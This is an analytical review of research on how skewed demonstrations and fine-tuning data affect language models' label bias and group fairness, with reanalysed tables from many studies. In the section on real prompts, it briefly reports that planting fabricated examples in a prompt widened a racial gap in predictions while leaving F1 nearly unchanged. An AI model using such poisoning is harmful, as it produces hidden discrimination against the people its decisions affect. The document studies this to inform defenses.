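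Xu and colleagues also asked the models to identify race from chest X-rays, which earlier specialized models could do with very high accuracy. All three refused under every wording the researchers tried. The researchers take their results as a sign that these general models are worse at recognizing groups than the specialized ones, and expect group majority label bias to increase as the models improve. The results on sex give some support to this, but the refusals don't, because a model may decline to name a patient's race and still respond to image features correlated with it.

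### If the prompt doesn't name the group

Leaving the group out of the prompt does not always stop models from learning different rates for different groups, as the skin experiment shows. Each demonstration consisted of an image, a question, the possible answers and the correct one, so the models could identify the group only from the photograph.

Text can also reveal a group through features that correlate with a protected attribute, which *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls proxies. In the Adult dataset, for instance, the "relationship" field can be "husband" or "wife", so deleting "sex: female" from a married woman's record changes very little. By the formula above, if the remaining fields identified sex correctly 90% of the time, nearly two thirds of the effect would remain.

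Removing proxies by hand may not be enough either. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models, then anonymized and reworded to be gender-neutral. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could still predict gender well for résumés by ChatGPT and Gemini, and moderately well for those by Qwen 3. Predictions of ethnicity were mostly near chance. The models may have written about men and women in more stereotyped ways than real applicants would write about themselves. But the difference between gender and ethnicity suggests that developers have to check each attribute separately.

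A mathematical correction to the data can even make a group easier to recognize. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) studied models built to predict one column of a table from labeled rows given as context. The researchers first applied a standard method that removes the linear correlation between the sensitive attribute and every other column. The model could then predict the sensitive attribute with 100% accuracy, and its decisions became less fair. The adjustment probably changed the values in a way that identified the group. For example, if it turned whole-number ages into 37.6 for women and 38.3 for men, the decimals would reveal the group. Adjusting only the labeled rows, and not the rows to be predicted, made the attribute much harder to recover and the decisions fairer.

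Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, offers some evidence on the other side. He varied job candidates' ethnicity through both their names and an explicit field, and most models showed no significant difference in whom they selected. Pooling all the decisions revealed a very small difference, which disappeared when he removed the explicit field. A difference that small could disappear for many reasons, and his prompts had no demonstrations. Still, models evidently don't act on every clue to a person's group. Running a test like Wang and colleagues' with and without the "sex" field would measure how much of a learned gap the proxies preserve.

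### Newer models

The controlled experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. The 2025 and 2026 studies below cover newer models and a wider range of decisions, but none of them varies only the base-rate gap.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, gave GPT-4o-mini 16 demonstrations for predicting income, reoffending and credit default. In two of their conditions, everyone in the prompt came from the disadvantaged group. Either half of these people had the favorable label (high income, no reoffending or no default) or all of them did. If the model learned a separate rate for that group, the second prompt should raise the group's rate of favorable predictions. Here are the demographic parity differences, averaged over three runs:

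| Decision and group | Half of the labels favorable | All labels favorable |
|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.152 | 0.128 |
| Income, by race | 0.108 | 0.076 |
| Reoffending, by sex | 0.070 | 0.183 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.505 | 0.553 |
| Credit default, by sex | 0.025 | 0.080 |
| Credit default, by age | 0.104 | 0.104 |

The disparity fell on both income tasks, rose on three others and stayed the same on the last. The income test sets had around 9,000 people, so sampling error in the test set isn't the main problem. But the measure ignores direction, so an increase might mean that the model had started to favor the previously disadvantaged group. The model might also have applied the all-favorable rate to everyone, because the prompt contained no examples from the other group. The results are a reason to doubt that adding successful examples from a group will reliably close the gap.

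Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that the test set affects the measured disparity. On income, the average demographic parity difference was 138% higher on random samples than on test sets of the same size balanced by group and label. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because men in the Adult data have high incomes more often than women, so even correct predictions would differ between the groups. The measure that uses only true positive rates rose by 50%, but a random sample of 512 people from Adult has only about 20 women with high incomes, so some of that rise is probably noise. A test set with equal outcome rates across groups, like the one Wang and colleagues used, helps isolate the effect of the prompt but may understate the disparity in actual use.

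Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, studied each group's share of the demonstrations, not its outcome rate. They asked models to detect glaucoma from eye images, picked the demonstrations in three ways, and compared results by patients' gender, race and ethnicity. The difference in accuracy between groups tended to be larger when their shares of the demonstrations were more unequal, with a correlation of 0.67. They conclude that this imbalance causes the unfairness.

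I don't think the data support that conclusion.

The correlation is based on nine data points, one for each combination of selection method and attribute, and mostly reflects differences between the attributes. Without any demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL already had an accuracy gap of 5 points for gender, 11 for race and 13 for ethnicity, and the imbalance in the demonstrations increased in the same order. Within race and within ethnicity, the selection method that gave the most unbalanced demonstrations had the smallest accuracy gap. For ethnicity, that method was random selection, with a gap of 8.5 points, compared with 12.7 and 15.0 for the other two.

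*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of unequal group sizes more cleanly. It gave nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, 39 statements about the behavior of two animal communities. One community had 18 good acts and eight bad ones, and the other had nine and four, so the share of good acts was 69% in both. Each model then had to choose a teammate from one of the communities. A second task asked it to invest in one of two companies, one with 16 good and eight bad reports and the other with eight and four. Except for two small models on the investment task, the models chose the larger group significantly more than half the time. People showed a weaker preference for the larger group.

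A preference for the larger group isn't necessarily a mistake, although Mai and colleagues treat an even split as the correct answer. The formula (1 + k) / (2 + n) gives estimated rates of good behavior of 67.9% for the larger community and 66.7% for the smaller. Someone who had to choose and wanted the better chance would pick the larger one every time. The experiment shows that group size affects the models' choices, but it doesn't show that they greatly misjudge the rates, because a forced choice can turn a tiny difference in belief into a unanimous decision.

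Hiring audits of recent models tend not to include in-context examples. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on matched pairs of résumés, and *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found differences of up to 12% in interview rates after adding realistic details about the employer. Both papers study biases that the models already have.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, studied hiring in which the examples build up as the model works. In each of 40 rounds, the model filled a job with a candidate from one of four fictional groups and learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every candidate had a 90% chance of success at every job. The jobs fell into four classes, such as doctors and teachers in one and janitors and cashiers in another. Wu and colleagues measured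 segregation by

stratification = 2 − average entropy of each group's jobs

The entropy is 2 bits if a group's jobs are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 if they are all in one. Random hiring scored 0.25, because a few hires per group are never perfectly even. Human participants scored 0.84, and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39, with OpenAI's o3 at 1.83. Newer and larger models segregated more than their predecessors.

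Each group's jobs mostly changed from one run to the next, which suggests that the models learned the pattern from early outcomes rather than from training. Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning is a partial exception. It was among the models that segregated the groups most, but its assignments varied much less between runs, so it may have had some prior preference for particular names or positions in the list.

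A careful Bayesian could fall into the same pattern. After one successful Tufa doctor, the estimated success rate is 2/3 for Tufa doctors and still 1/2 for the three untried groups. A decision-maker who always picks the highest estimate will keep hiring Tufa doctors and never find out that the others are just as good. This doesn't lower the expected score, which is 36 out of 40 whoever gets the jobs. The models were following the goal in the prompt, which rewarded successful hires and not equal treatment. But each hire adds another example from the favored group, and the record looks increasingly like evidence of a real difference.

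Wu and colleagues then had the models place refugees in cities, a similar task, and gave them more information about each person. Adding age and education lowered the stratification score by 0.70 on average. Adding hair color and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by only 0.42, so the models seem to rely less on group membership when they have another plausible explanation for the outcomes. That may partly explain why a moderate gap had so little effect on the income records, which included education, occupation and working hours as well as sex.

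## Is the effect weaker than that of fine-tuning on skewed data?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, gave models the same 16 examples either in a prompt or as training data. As the labels became more skewed, scores fell three to five times as fast with fine-tuning as with prompting. Much of that difference comes from tasks on which the models did little better than guessing, so it may not hold for models that can do the task. In figures from Li and colleagues, gaps between groups of people were about as large with demonstrations as with fine-tuning. The two methods differ more clearly in how long their effects last and how far they spread.

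### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same model, the same examples and the same test set. It also varies how skewed the examples are, because fine-tuning changes a model's answers even when the training data are balanced. Most studies put a few dozen examples in the prompt but fine-tune on hundreds or thousands, so if fine-tuning has a larger effect, the extra data may be the only reason.

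Skewed data affects a model differently in fine-tuning than it does in context. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to bring its probability for the correct label closer to 1. With two labels and the usual training objective, an example labeled "positive" raises the log-odds of "positive" in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability of "positive", and an example labeled "negative" lowers them in proportion to p.

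Suppose a model starts at p = 0.5 for every input and can only shift all its log-odds together. With 15 positive examples and one negative, the upward pushes add up to 7.5 and the downward push is 0.5. Training settles where the two cancel:

15 × (1 − p) = p, so p = 15/16, or 94%

In this simple case, training moves the model's average probability to the base rate of the training data. A real model can also learn to tell the inputs apart, but with so few examples, a general shift may be easiest to learn.

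A prompt doesn't force such a match, because the weights stay fixed and the model's response to 15 positive examples out of 16 depends on how it learned to use examples during earlier training. Still, a Bayesian reasoner who began with every base rate equally plausible would estimate 16/18, or 89%, from the same 16 labels. So in principle, the shift from a prompt need not be much smaller than the shift from fine-tuning.

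Unlike fine-tuning, demonstrations affect only the prompts that contain them. But if a company puts the same eight demonstrations in every request, their skew affects every decision until someone edits the template.

### The same 16 examples, used both ways

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested GPT2-Large, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which have between 774 million and 6.7 billion weights. (A different Wang led the tests on income records.) Three of the six datasets have two labels, and the others have three, four and six. On the two-label tasks, the rarer label was 100%, 45% or 7% as common as the other, which for 16 examples means splits of 8–8, 11–5 and 15–1. The researchers repeated everything with five random seeds and measured macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. These are the results for the mildest and the strongest skew:

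| Tasks | Model | Fine-tuned, mildest | Fine-tuned, strongest | In prompt, mildest | In prompt, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | GPT2-Large | 52.8 | 36.4 | 49.1 | 46.1 |
| Two labels | GPT2-XL | 51.7 | 35.3 | 41.1 | 39.3 |
| Two labels | GPT-J | 52.4 | 34.3 | 52.5 | 53.5 |
| More labels | GPT2-Large | 48.1 | 33.2 | 25.6 | 21.8 |
| More labels | GPT2-XL | 44.6 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 36.4 |
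| More labels | GPT-J | 47.4 | 36.3 | 48.7 | 38.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that label imbalance matters little in a prompt and that fine-tuning is more sensitive to it. But the two-label scores need careful interpretation. On a balanced test set, random guessing scores a macro-F1 of about 50, and always giving the same answer scores about 33. The fine-tuned models scored 52 to 53 after balanced training, so they had learned almost nothing about the task. After training on a 15–1 split they scored 34 to 36, so they must have given the same answer nearly every time.

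Both kinds of model would be right about half the time. They had hardly any skill to lose, so the drop in macro-F1 reflects a change in which label they preferred. The drop is good evidence that fine-tuning on very skewed data can produce majority label bias, but we can learn little from it about how much the skew would harm a competent model.

The prompted models also had little skill on these tasks. GPT2-XL scored only 41 with balanced demonstrations, so its score couldn't fall much. A model guessing without skill would score 41 if it gave one of the two labels about 90% of the time, so GPT2-XL probably favored one label before the researchers added any skew. GPT-J's average could have fallen more, but it stayed steady. However, its scores at the strongest skew had a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with half a point after fine-tuning, so the average could hide large effects in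 individual cases.

GPT-J's results on the tasks with more labels are a better test. Fine-tuning and in-context learning started at similar levels, clearly above chance, and accuracy fell by 11.1 points with fine-tuning and 10.5 with in-context learning. GPT2-XL also started well above chance on these tasks, and its scores fell by 6.1 and 3.2 points, respectively. Each average covers only three datasets, and the scores vary a lot, but they don't support a threefold to fivefold difference.

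Low sensitivity to skew is also a poor reason to choose a method if its scores are low throughout. On the tasks with more labels, GPT2-Large lost only 3.8 points when the skewed examples were in the prompt and 14.9 when it was fine-tuned on them, but the fine-tuned version still scored 11 points higher at the strongest skew.

GPT-J did use the labels in its prompt. When the researchers replaced correct labels in the prompt with wrong ones, its scores fell almost as fast as when it was fine-tuned on wrong labels. On the two-label tasks, they fell from 54.0 with correct labels to 37.8 with entirely wrong ones. To explain why the mix mattered less in the prompt, Wang and colleagues added up the attention on each label's words in film-review prompts. Even when one label had ten times as many examples, the two totals stayed close, with a ratio between 0.83 and 0.91 in GPT-J. But in the attention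 heads that copy labels, Yu and Ananiadou found that the total for a label dropped when they removed one of its examples. Wang and colleagues' measure doesn't single out those heads, so it may miss the attention that affects the model's decisions.

### Fine-tuning a larger model on 16 examples

Reif and Schwartz had more success with 16 training examples per task. They trained Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B for five passes over the examples, using Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They used the same prompt in training and testing, with instructions and zero, eight or 16 further demonstrations.

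LoRA improved task performance considerably in every setting. It also made accuracy more even across labels, although substantial differences remained. But the models' average label probabilities moved further from an even split, which Reif and Schwartz interpret as a subtler bias that persists after fine-tuning.

A more confident model can produce both results at once. Suppose half the test cases are truly A and half truly B. Before training, the model gives A a probability of 0.55 every time, so its BiasScore is only 0.05 although it always answers A. After training, it gives 0.95 to whichever label it picks and gets 90% of the A cases and 70% of the B cases right. The average probability of A is now

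½ × (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05) + ½ × (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.59

That is 0.09 from an even split, so BiasScore nearly doubles, while the relative standard deviation of accuracy drops from 1 to 0.125. Judged only by its decisions, the second model is much less biased.

This experiment shows that fine-tuning on a few examples doesn't necessarily strengthen a preference for one label. It can't show how skewed data affects fine-tuning, because Reif and Schwartz didn't deliberately skew the training examples. Their LoRA models also received 16 more examples than the comparison models.

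### Group gaps on income, credit and reoffending

A skewed training set can reduce bias if the model was even more biased before. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, found this with GPT-3.5 on three datasets: Adult, German Credit, which classifies bank customers as good or bad risks, and COMPAS, which records whether defendants reoffended within two years. They tried the model with no demonstrations, with 50 random ones for each test case, with 50 whose labels they had flipped, and after fine-tuning on the full training set. The table shows the absolute gaps between groups, by sex for income and credit and by race for reoffending:

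| Data | Gap in | Zero-shot | 50 demonstrations | 50 with flipped labels | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Positive predictions | 0.399 | 0.257 | 0.148 | 0.190 |
| Income | True positive rate | 0.483 | 0.271 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Reoffending | Positive predictions | 0.423 | 0.252 | 0.028 | 0.193 |
| Reoffending | True positive rate | 0.334 | 0.214 | 0.077 | 0.148 |
| Credit | Positive predictions | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.057 | 0.087 |
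| Credit | True positive rate | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.170 | 0.141 |

In predictions of income and reoffending, demonstrations narrowed the gaps between groups, and fine-tuning narrowed them further. Both datasets are skewed. In Adult, the income dataset, about 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, a gap of roughly 0.19. Without examples, GPT-3.5 produced a gap about twice that size. Fifty demonstrations moved it about two thirds of the way to the gap in the data, and fine-tuning moved it all the way. The model may have learned the skew of the examples in both cases, and learned it more completely from the full training set. But that set had tens of thousands of examples, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning has more effect per example.

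The large zero-shot gaps come partly from the model's use of group labels. When Liu and colleagues deleted sex from the income records, the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.483 to 0.273, about the same drop as with 50 demonstrations. They argue that a bias from pretraining remains even after the model sees examples, because conventional models have smaller gaps. This is less clear for predictions of reoffending, where the gap in positive predictions with 50 demonstrations was 0.252, slightly below the 0.271 of a random forest and the 0.280 of a small neural network, both trained on the full data.

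German Credit doesn't fit the pattern. Zero-shot GPT-3.5 classified about 98% of both men and women as good risks, so it had almost no gap and was right only about half the time. Fine-tuning widened both gaps, contrary to the paper's summary that it reduced unfairness on all the datasets. A small sample could explain some of this. One true positive rate for women was 0.842 in all five runs, which fits 16 out of 19, so the test set may have had as few as 19 women with good credit.

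#### Flipped labels and resampled training data

Flipping the labels narrowed the gaps on income and reoffending the most, but it also lowered accuracy. On income, accuracy fell from 90% to 68% for women and from 78% to 61% for men. On reoffending, it fell below the 50% expected from random guessing for both racial groups.

Flipping also reverses the overall mix of labels. Most people in Adult have low incomes, so most of the flipped examples were labeled "high". The remaining figures imply that the share of women whom GPT-3.5 predicted to have high incomes rose from 8% to nearly 40%. A model that predicts "high" that often will find most high earners among both men and women, which almost automatically narrows the gap in true positive rates. Liu and colleagues see the narrower gaps as a sign of bias inherited from pretraining, but the changed label mix could account for much of the result.

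A later test suggests that flipping labels is unreliable. In experiments with GPT-4o-mini, Li and colleagues also changed selected labels to weaken the link between group and outcome. A woman's "low income" might become "high income", for example. Flipping increased the demographic parity difference in four of six tests, compared with ordinary random demonstrations. The largest improvement was in predicting reoffending, where the difference by race fell from 0.393 to 0.235, but accuracy also fell from 63% to 44%.

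Liu and colleagues also resampled the training data before fine-tuning, either repeating members of the smaller group or dropping members of the larger one. They report that this often helps conventional models but not GPT-3.5. Their figures are more mixed:

- On income, oversampling raised GPT-3.5's gap in true positive rates from 0.071 to 0.226.
- On reoffending, oversampling raised its gap in positive predictions from 0.193 to 0.212, while undersampling lowered it to 0.150. The same gap fell from 0.271 to 0.250 for the oversampled random forest and from 0.280 to 0.249 for the neural network. Undersampling hardly changed either.
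- On credit, oversampling lowered GPT-3.5's gap in positive predictions from 0.087 to 0.060, and undersampling raised it to 0.127.

If resampling only makes the groups equal in size, it leaves the base-rate gap unchanged, so there is little reason to expect it to close these gaps.

#### A comparison on GPT-4o-mini

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model and larger credit datasets. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 80% of each dataset and gave the prompted version 16 random demonstrations. The last column gives the average for four kinds of conventional model trained on the same data. All figures are demographic parity differences.

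| Decision and group | Zero-shot | 16 demonstrations | Fine-tuned | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.168 | 0.181 |
| Income, by race | 0.213 | 0.124 | 0.093 | 0.098 |
| Reoffending, by sex | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.224 | 0.284 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.608 | 0.393 | 0.432 | 0.287 |
| Credit default, by sex | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Credit default, by age | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
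| Average | 0.237 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.154 |

Prompting with sixteen demonstrations and fine-tuning on a full training set led to the same average gap. Fine-tuning was much more accurate, at 79% on average against 68%, but no fairer by this measure. In their summary, Li and colleagues report a 42% smaller gap after fine-tuning, but that figure covers only models fine-tuned on data that the researchers had first corrected for bias. It compares them with an average over eight ways of choosing or altering demonstrations.

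Except on reoffending, the fine-tuned gaps are close to those of the conventional models, which have no pretraining and learn only from the training data. This supports the idea that fine-tuning largely replaces a model's own gap with the one in the training data. Demonstrations may have a similar effect in stronger models. On income by race, the zero-shot gaps of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking ranged from 0.149 to 0.305. With 16 random demonstrations, they ranged from 0.122 to 0.141.

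Li and colleagues did not fine-tune those four models, and they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on only one split of each dataset, so their results don't show how much training runs differ by chance. They also didn't vary how skewed the training data were. No comparison has yet varied the skew of both the in-context examples and the fine-tuning data with a current leading model.

### Text length as a cue

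Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, skewed prompts and fine-tuning data in the same way. To make text length predict the label, they took the longest texts with one label and the shortest with the other, and either put 16 of these examples in a prompt or used LoRA to fine-tune on 200. They tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether two sentences mean the same thing.

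In both settings, models did well on test texts whose length fit their label and badly on the rest, as expected if they relied on length. In prompts, length generally began to affect predictions at around eight examples, and the effect grew stronger as the number rose to 32. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words or punctuation marks between the labels was enough to produce the effect. Larger models were not consistently more or less susceptible.

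The researchers used 16 examples in one setting and 200 in the other, and they give no single figure for the strength of the cue, so the experiment doesn't show which method has the larger effect per example. They also tried to undo the fine-tuned cue with demonstrations, and 16 randomly chosen ones largely removed it from Llama 3 8B. When the demonstrations had the opposite link between length and label, the model picked up that link and made the reverse errors.

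In that test, 16 examples in the prompt had a stronger effect than 200 fine-tuning examples. This suggests that skew in a prompt is not always the weaker influence. The test also shows a limit to using demonstrations to correct a bias, since a set that overcorrects can introduce a new one.

Another possible explanation for the success of the random demonstrations is that adding any demonstrations makes the prompt look different from the fine-tuning prompts, which alone might weaken the cue. The reversed demonstrations show that content matters too, but not how much of the repair was due to it.

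### Persistence and reversal

Evidence from models that take both images and text suggests that changing the prompt can weaken a fine-tuned bias. In *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned such models on ten common and ten rare classes. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, they had up to 750 images for each common class and five for each rare one. Accuracy on common classes quickly approached 100%, while accuracy on rare ones fell below its level before fine-tuning.

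The prompts contained no demonstrations, but most described what the classes look like. When the researchers tested a model with a different description from the one used in training, it recognized more images from the rare classes. On Food-101, the share it recognized rose from 65.7% to 71.7% on average, and to 75.7% with the best alternative prompt. Rare-class accuracy rose for all six models on all four datasets in the main comparison, though accuracy on common classes sometimes fell. Switching between prompts without descriptions didn't help.

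Ben Baruch and colleagues also split each layer's computation into the part the original model would have done and the part that fine-tuning added. A new description reduced the influence of the added part. When they scaled that part down directly, the new description lost much of its advantage. Fine-tuning had therefore suppressed some of what the models knew about rare classes without erasing it. The recovery was only partial in some cases. On PlantNet-300K, a set of plant photographs, the share of rare-class images identified rose from 9.8% to 13.6% on average.

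Fine-tuning can also carry a label mix into tasks that were not part of the training. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, used LoRA to train Llama 3.2 3B on product reviews from the retailer Flipkart. About 20% of the reviews were negative, and in a second version the researchers raised that to 50%. They then tested both models on other datasets:

| Test data | Before fine-tuning | Trained on 20% negative | Trained on 50% negative |
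|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 51.5% | 77.2% | 57.8% |
| Toxic text (Pile) | 38.5% | 39.1% | 50.1% |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 31.8% | 38.7% | 38.8% |

Balancing the training data helped on toxic text, hurt on film reviews and made no difference on Amazon reviews. On film reviews, the model trained on balanced data called too many reviews negative. Krishna and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat long texts as negative, because negative Flipkart reviews are longer than positive ones. They did not test this by controlling for length, and changing the label mix also changed which reviews the model saw. Still, the choice of Flipkart training data changed accuracy on film reviews by almost 20 points. Flipkart reviews used as in-context examples could do that only if they were in the prompt for the film reviews.

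A developer can completely reverse the effect of demonstrations by deleting them. Removing the weights that LoRA added also restores the original model, but the model loses everything it learned about the task. Either way, the model returns to its earlier biases, which may be worse. For GPT-3.5 on the income data, deleting the 50 demonstrations would widen the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.271 to 0.483.

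## How do skewed examples get into real prompts, and can they be planted?

Skewed examples usually get into prompts by accident. A developer may pick a few cases that come to mind, draw examples from records in which one answer is rare, or use a search program to find the records most like each new case. Someone can also plant them. In one experiment, fabricating 24 of the 80 examples in a prompt widened a racial gap in later predictions by 4 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, and hardly changed overall F1.

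### Picking and drawing examples

Hand-picked sets of examples are often small, which limits how balanced they can be. On a yes/no task, for instance, any set of three has a majority label. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), which tests whether models link pronouns to occupations in stereotyped ways, uses a prompt with three hand-written examples: one that fits the stereotype, one that goes against it, and an ambiguous one for which the right answer is "Unknown". This set covers each kind of case once but leaves little room to vary anything else.

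Drawing examples at random also often gives an uneven set, and if the pool is imbalanced, rare labels are often missing entirely. In the Emotion dataset, for example, 33.5% of texts are labelled "joy" and only 3.6% "surprise" (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning*). About three quarters of random sets of eight texts from this dataset would contain no "surprise" example.

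### Retrieving similar examples

Many systems choose examples separately for each query. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the basic method, in which a program turns each text into a list of numbers, compares the query's list with those of the stored examples, and puts the closest matches in the prompt. Some later versions are also designed to make the chosen examples varied.

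The label mix then depends on the query as well as the pool. Suppose a pool has nine "low" records for every "high" one, and managers are three times as common among high earners as among low earners. Among the managers in the pool, low earners outnumber high earners 9 to 3, so a search for eight managers would return about six "low" examples and two "high" ones. The same search in an evenly split pool would return about two "low" examples and six "high" ones.

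A skewed retrieved set can be good evidence. If the pool matches the population, odds of 3 to 1 for "low" are right for a manager. But the query also states that the person is a manager, so a model that treated the six "low" labels as a base rate and then weighed the person's job would count the job twice and arrive at even odds. The pool may also differ from the population served, a situation that *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) analyzes.

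Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested ways of choosing examples for six models that caption photographs. The pool of examples had 538 photographs of men and 267 of women, and the test set had 1,065 of each. They counted a caption as wrong if it gave the wrong gender. With eight random examples, Phi-3.5-vision's error rate was 1.0 percentage point higher for women than for men. The difference was 1.9 points with examples only of men, and 2.25 and 2.35 points when two kinds of similarity search chose the examples.

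These differences are small. A gap of 2.25 points means about 24 more errors on women, and at least three of the six models showed little extra bias from retrieval. Still, similarity search didn't correct the imbalance in the pool. Cutting the pool to equal numbers of men and women recovered only part of the loss, since the closest matches to a photograph can still be mostly of one gender.

The gender mix had no such effect when the models answered questions about photographs. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the mix matters only when the answer contains gendered words. The model has to write "man" or "woman" in a caption, so a set of mostly male examples also has an uneven mix of labels.

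### The cost of an imbalanced pool

Gao and colleagues measured how an imbalanced pool of examples affects accuracy on four datasets of reviews and topics. They made the largest class 10, 50 or 100 times the size of the smallest, chose examples from the pool by six methods, and tested on equal numbers from every class. With 16 examples in the prompt, the average accuracy of OPT-6.7B, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, fell from 58.2% with an even pool to 53.5% at a ratio of 10, 48.8% at 50 and 46.7% at 100. On a dataset of news topics, most of the drop came from the rare classes.

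Similarity search lost about as much accuracy as random selection. On the news dataset, its accuracy with 16 examples fell from 88.8% to 68.0% at a ratio of 100, while random selection fell from 70.6% to 48.3%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers kept the rare classes at 50 examples each and enlarged the common ones to 5,000, so a shortage of rare examples doesn't fully explain the loss.

The following figures are averages for two of the datasets. The last column shows the effect of a remedy that Gao and colleagues propose.

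| Model | Even pool | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 100, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 68.7% | 54.3% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.9% | 65.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.5% | 77.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.5% | 76.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.9% | 75.0% | 79.8% |

The stronger models lost less, but they still lost 6 to 9 points. The even test set makes the pool's mix misleading by design.

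#### Reweighting by class

The remedy changes the score that decides which examples go into the prompt:

new score = (w + β) × original score

The class weight w compensates for a class's rarity. It equals (1 − α) / (1 − αⁿ), where n is the number of examples in the class, N is the number in the pool, and α = (N − 1)/N. In a pool of 900 "low" and 100 "high" examples, "high" gets about 6.2 times the weight of "low". With w alone, a "high" example with a similarity of 0.2 would rank above a "low" one with a similarity of 0.9, and the prompt would fill up with barely relevant examples.

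The second term, β, is the conditional bias. It allows for the chance that the pool's examples of a class are not typical of it. In practice, it also reduces the effect of the class weight. If β were 0.05 for both classes in this example, "high" would have an advantage of only 17%. To find β, the researchers set aside 100 examples, split equally among the classes, and search for the value that gives the fewest errors on them.

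The mathematical justification is incomplete. Gao and colleagues show that weighting each pool case's error by w + β gives the expected error in the target population, but this doesn't imply that a similarity score should have the same weight. The support for the method is therefore mainly experimental. With OPT-6.7B and 16 examples, it raised average accuracy at a ratio of 100 by 5.42 points, from 46.74% to 52.16%, recovering nearly half of the accuracy lost to the imbalance. With eight examples, the gain was 5.69 points.

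The method worked better than simpler corrections. On the Emotion data, it raised macro-F1 from about 32 to 37, while trimming the common classes gave 34 and taking the same number of examples from every class gave slightly under 32. Taking equal numbers can discard useful matches, because the most similar examples often share the query's label.

Calibrating label scores has the same drawback. On the news data, three calibration methods did about as well as reweighting at a ratio of 100, with accuracies of 74% to 76%. But with an even pool, they lowered accuracy from 84% to between 76% and 80%, while reweighting left it unchanged. Reweighting, however, needs enough examples of the rarest class to build the even subset.

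### Accurate selections with unequal errors

A selection method can improve accuracy and still leave large differences between groups. *The Silent Amplifier* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to choose examples: at random, by similarity, by how predictable the text is to the model, and by determinantal point processes (DPP), which account for both relevance and variety. The models identified emotions in sentences about men and women, or judged whether online comments were toxic. The researchers repeated each test with different random draws and reported the average and worst results.

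The gap below is the largest difference between men and women in the share of any one emotion that the model recognized:

| Model | Selection | Average accuracy | Average gap | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Random | 84% | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| GPT-J-6B | DPP | 93% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| OPT-6.7B | Random | 81% | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| OPT-6.7B | DPP | 87% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| OPT-13B | Random | 82% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
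| OPT-13B | DPP | 89% | 0.13 | 0.38 |

DPP made all three models more accurate, but the worst gap fell substantially for only one. On toxic comments, DPP raised OPT-13B's accuracy from 87% to 89%, while the average gap in the model's most unequal type of error rose from 0.05 to 0.15.

Guo and colleagues conclude that examples can amplify bias. Compared with zero-shot prompts, randomly chosen examples often lowered the average bias but raised the worst bias in several models. The worst case matters because a developer who uses one fixed prompt gets only one set of examples, which could be a bad one. But the worst bias found tends to rise as more sets are tested, and zero-shot prompts have no examples to vary, so the increase may partly reflect the number of sets tested.

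The average gaps in the table are also close to what chance would produce. The published rates mostly differ by multiples of about 0.04, so there were probably about 25 test sentences for each combination of gender and emotion. With that many sentences, if a model had an 80% chance of recognizing each emotion for both genders, the largest of the four gaps would still average about 0.17.

The worst result is too large to dismiss this way. With one set of examples, OPT-6.7B recognized 88% of the sad sentences about women but 42% of those about men, and labeled most of the rest "fear". Without examples, the figures were 52% and 68%. However, the same examples narrowed the gap for anger from 32 points to 9, so they partly moved the unequal treatment from anger to sadness.

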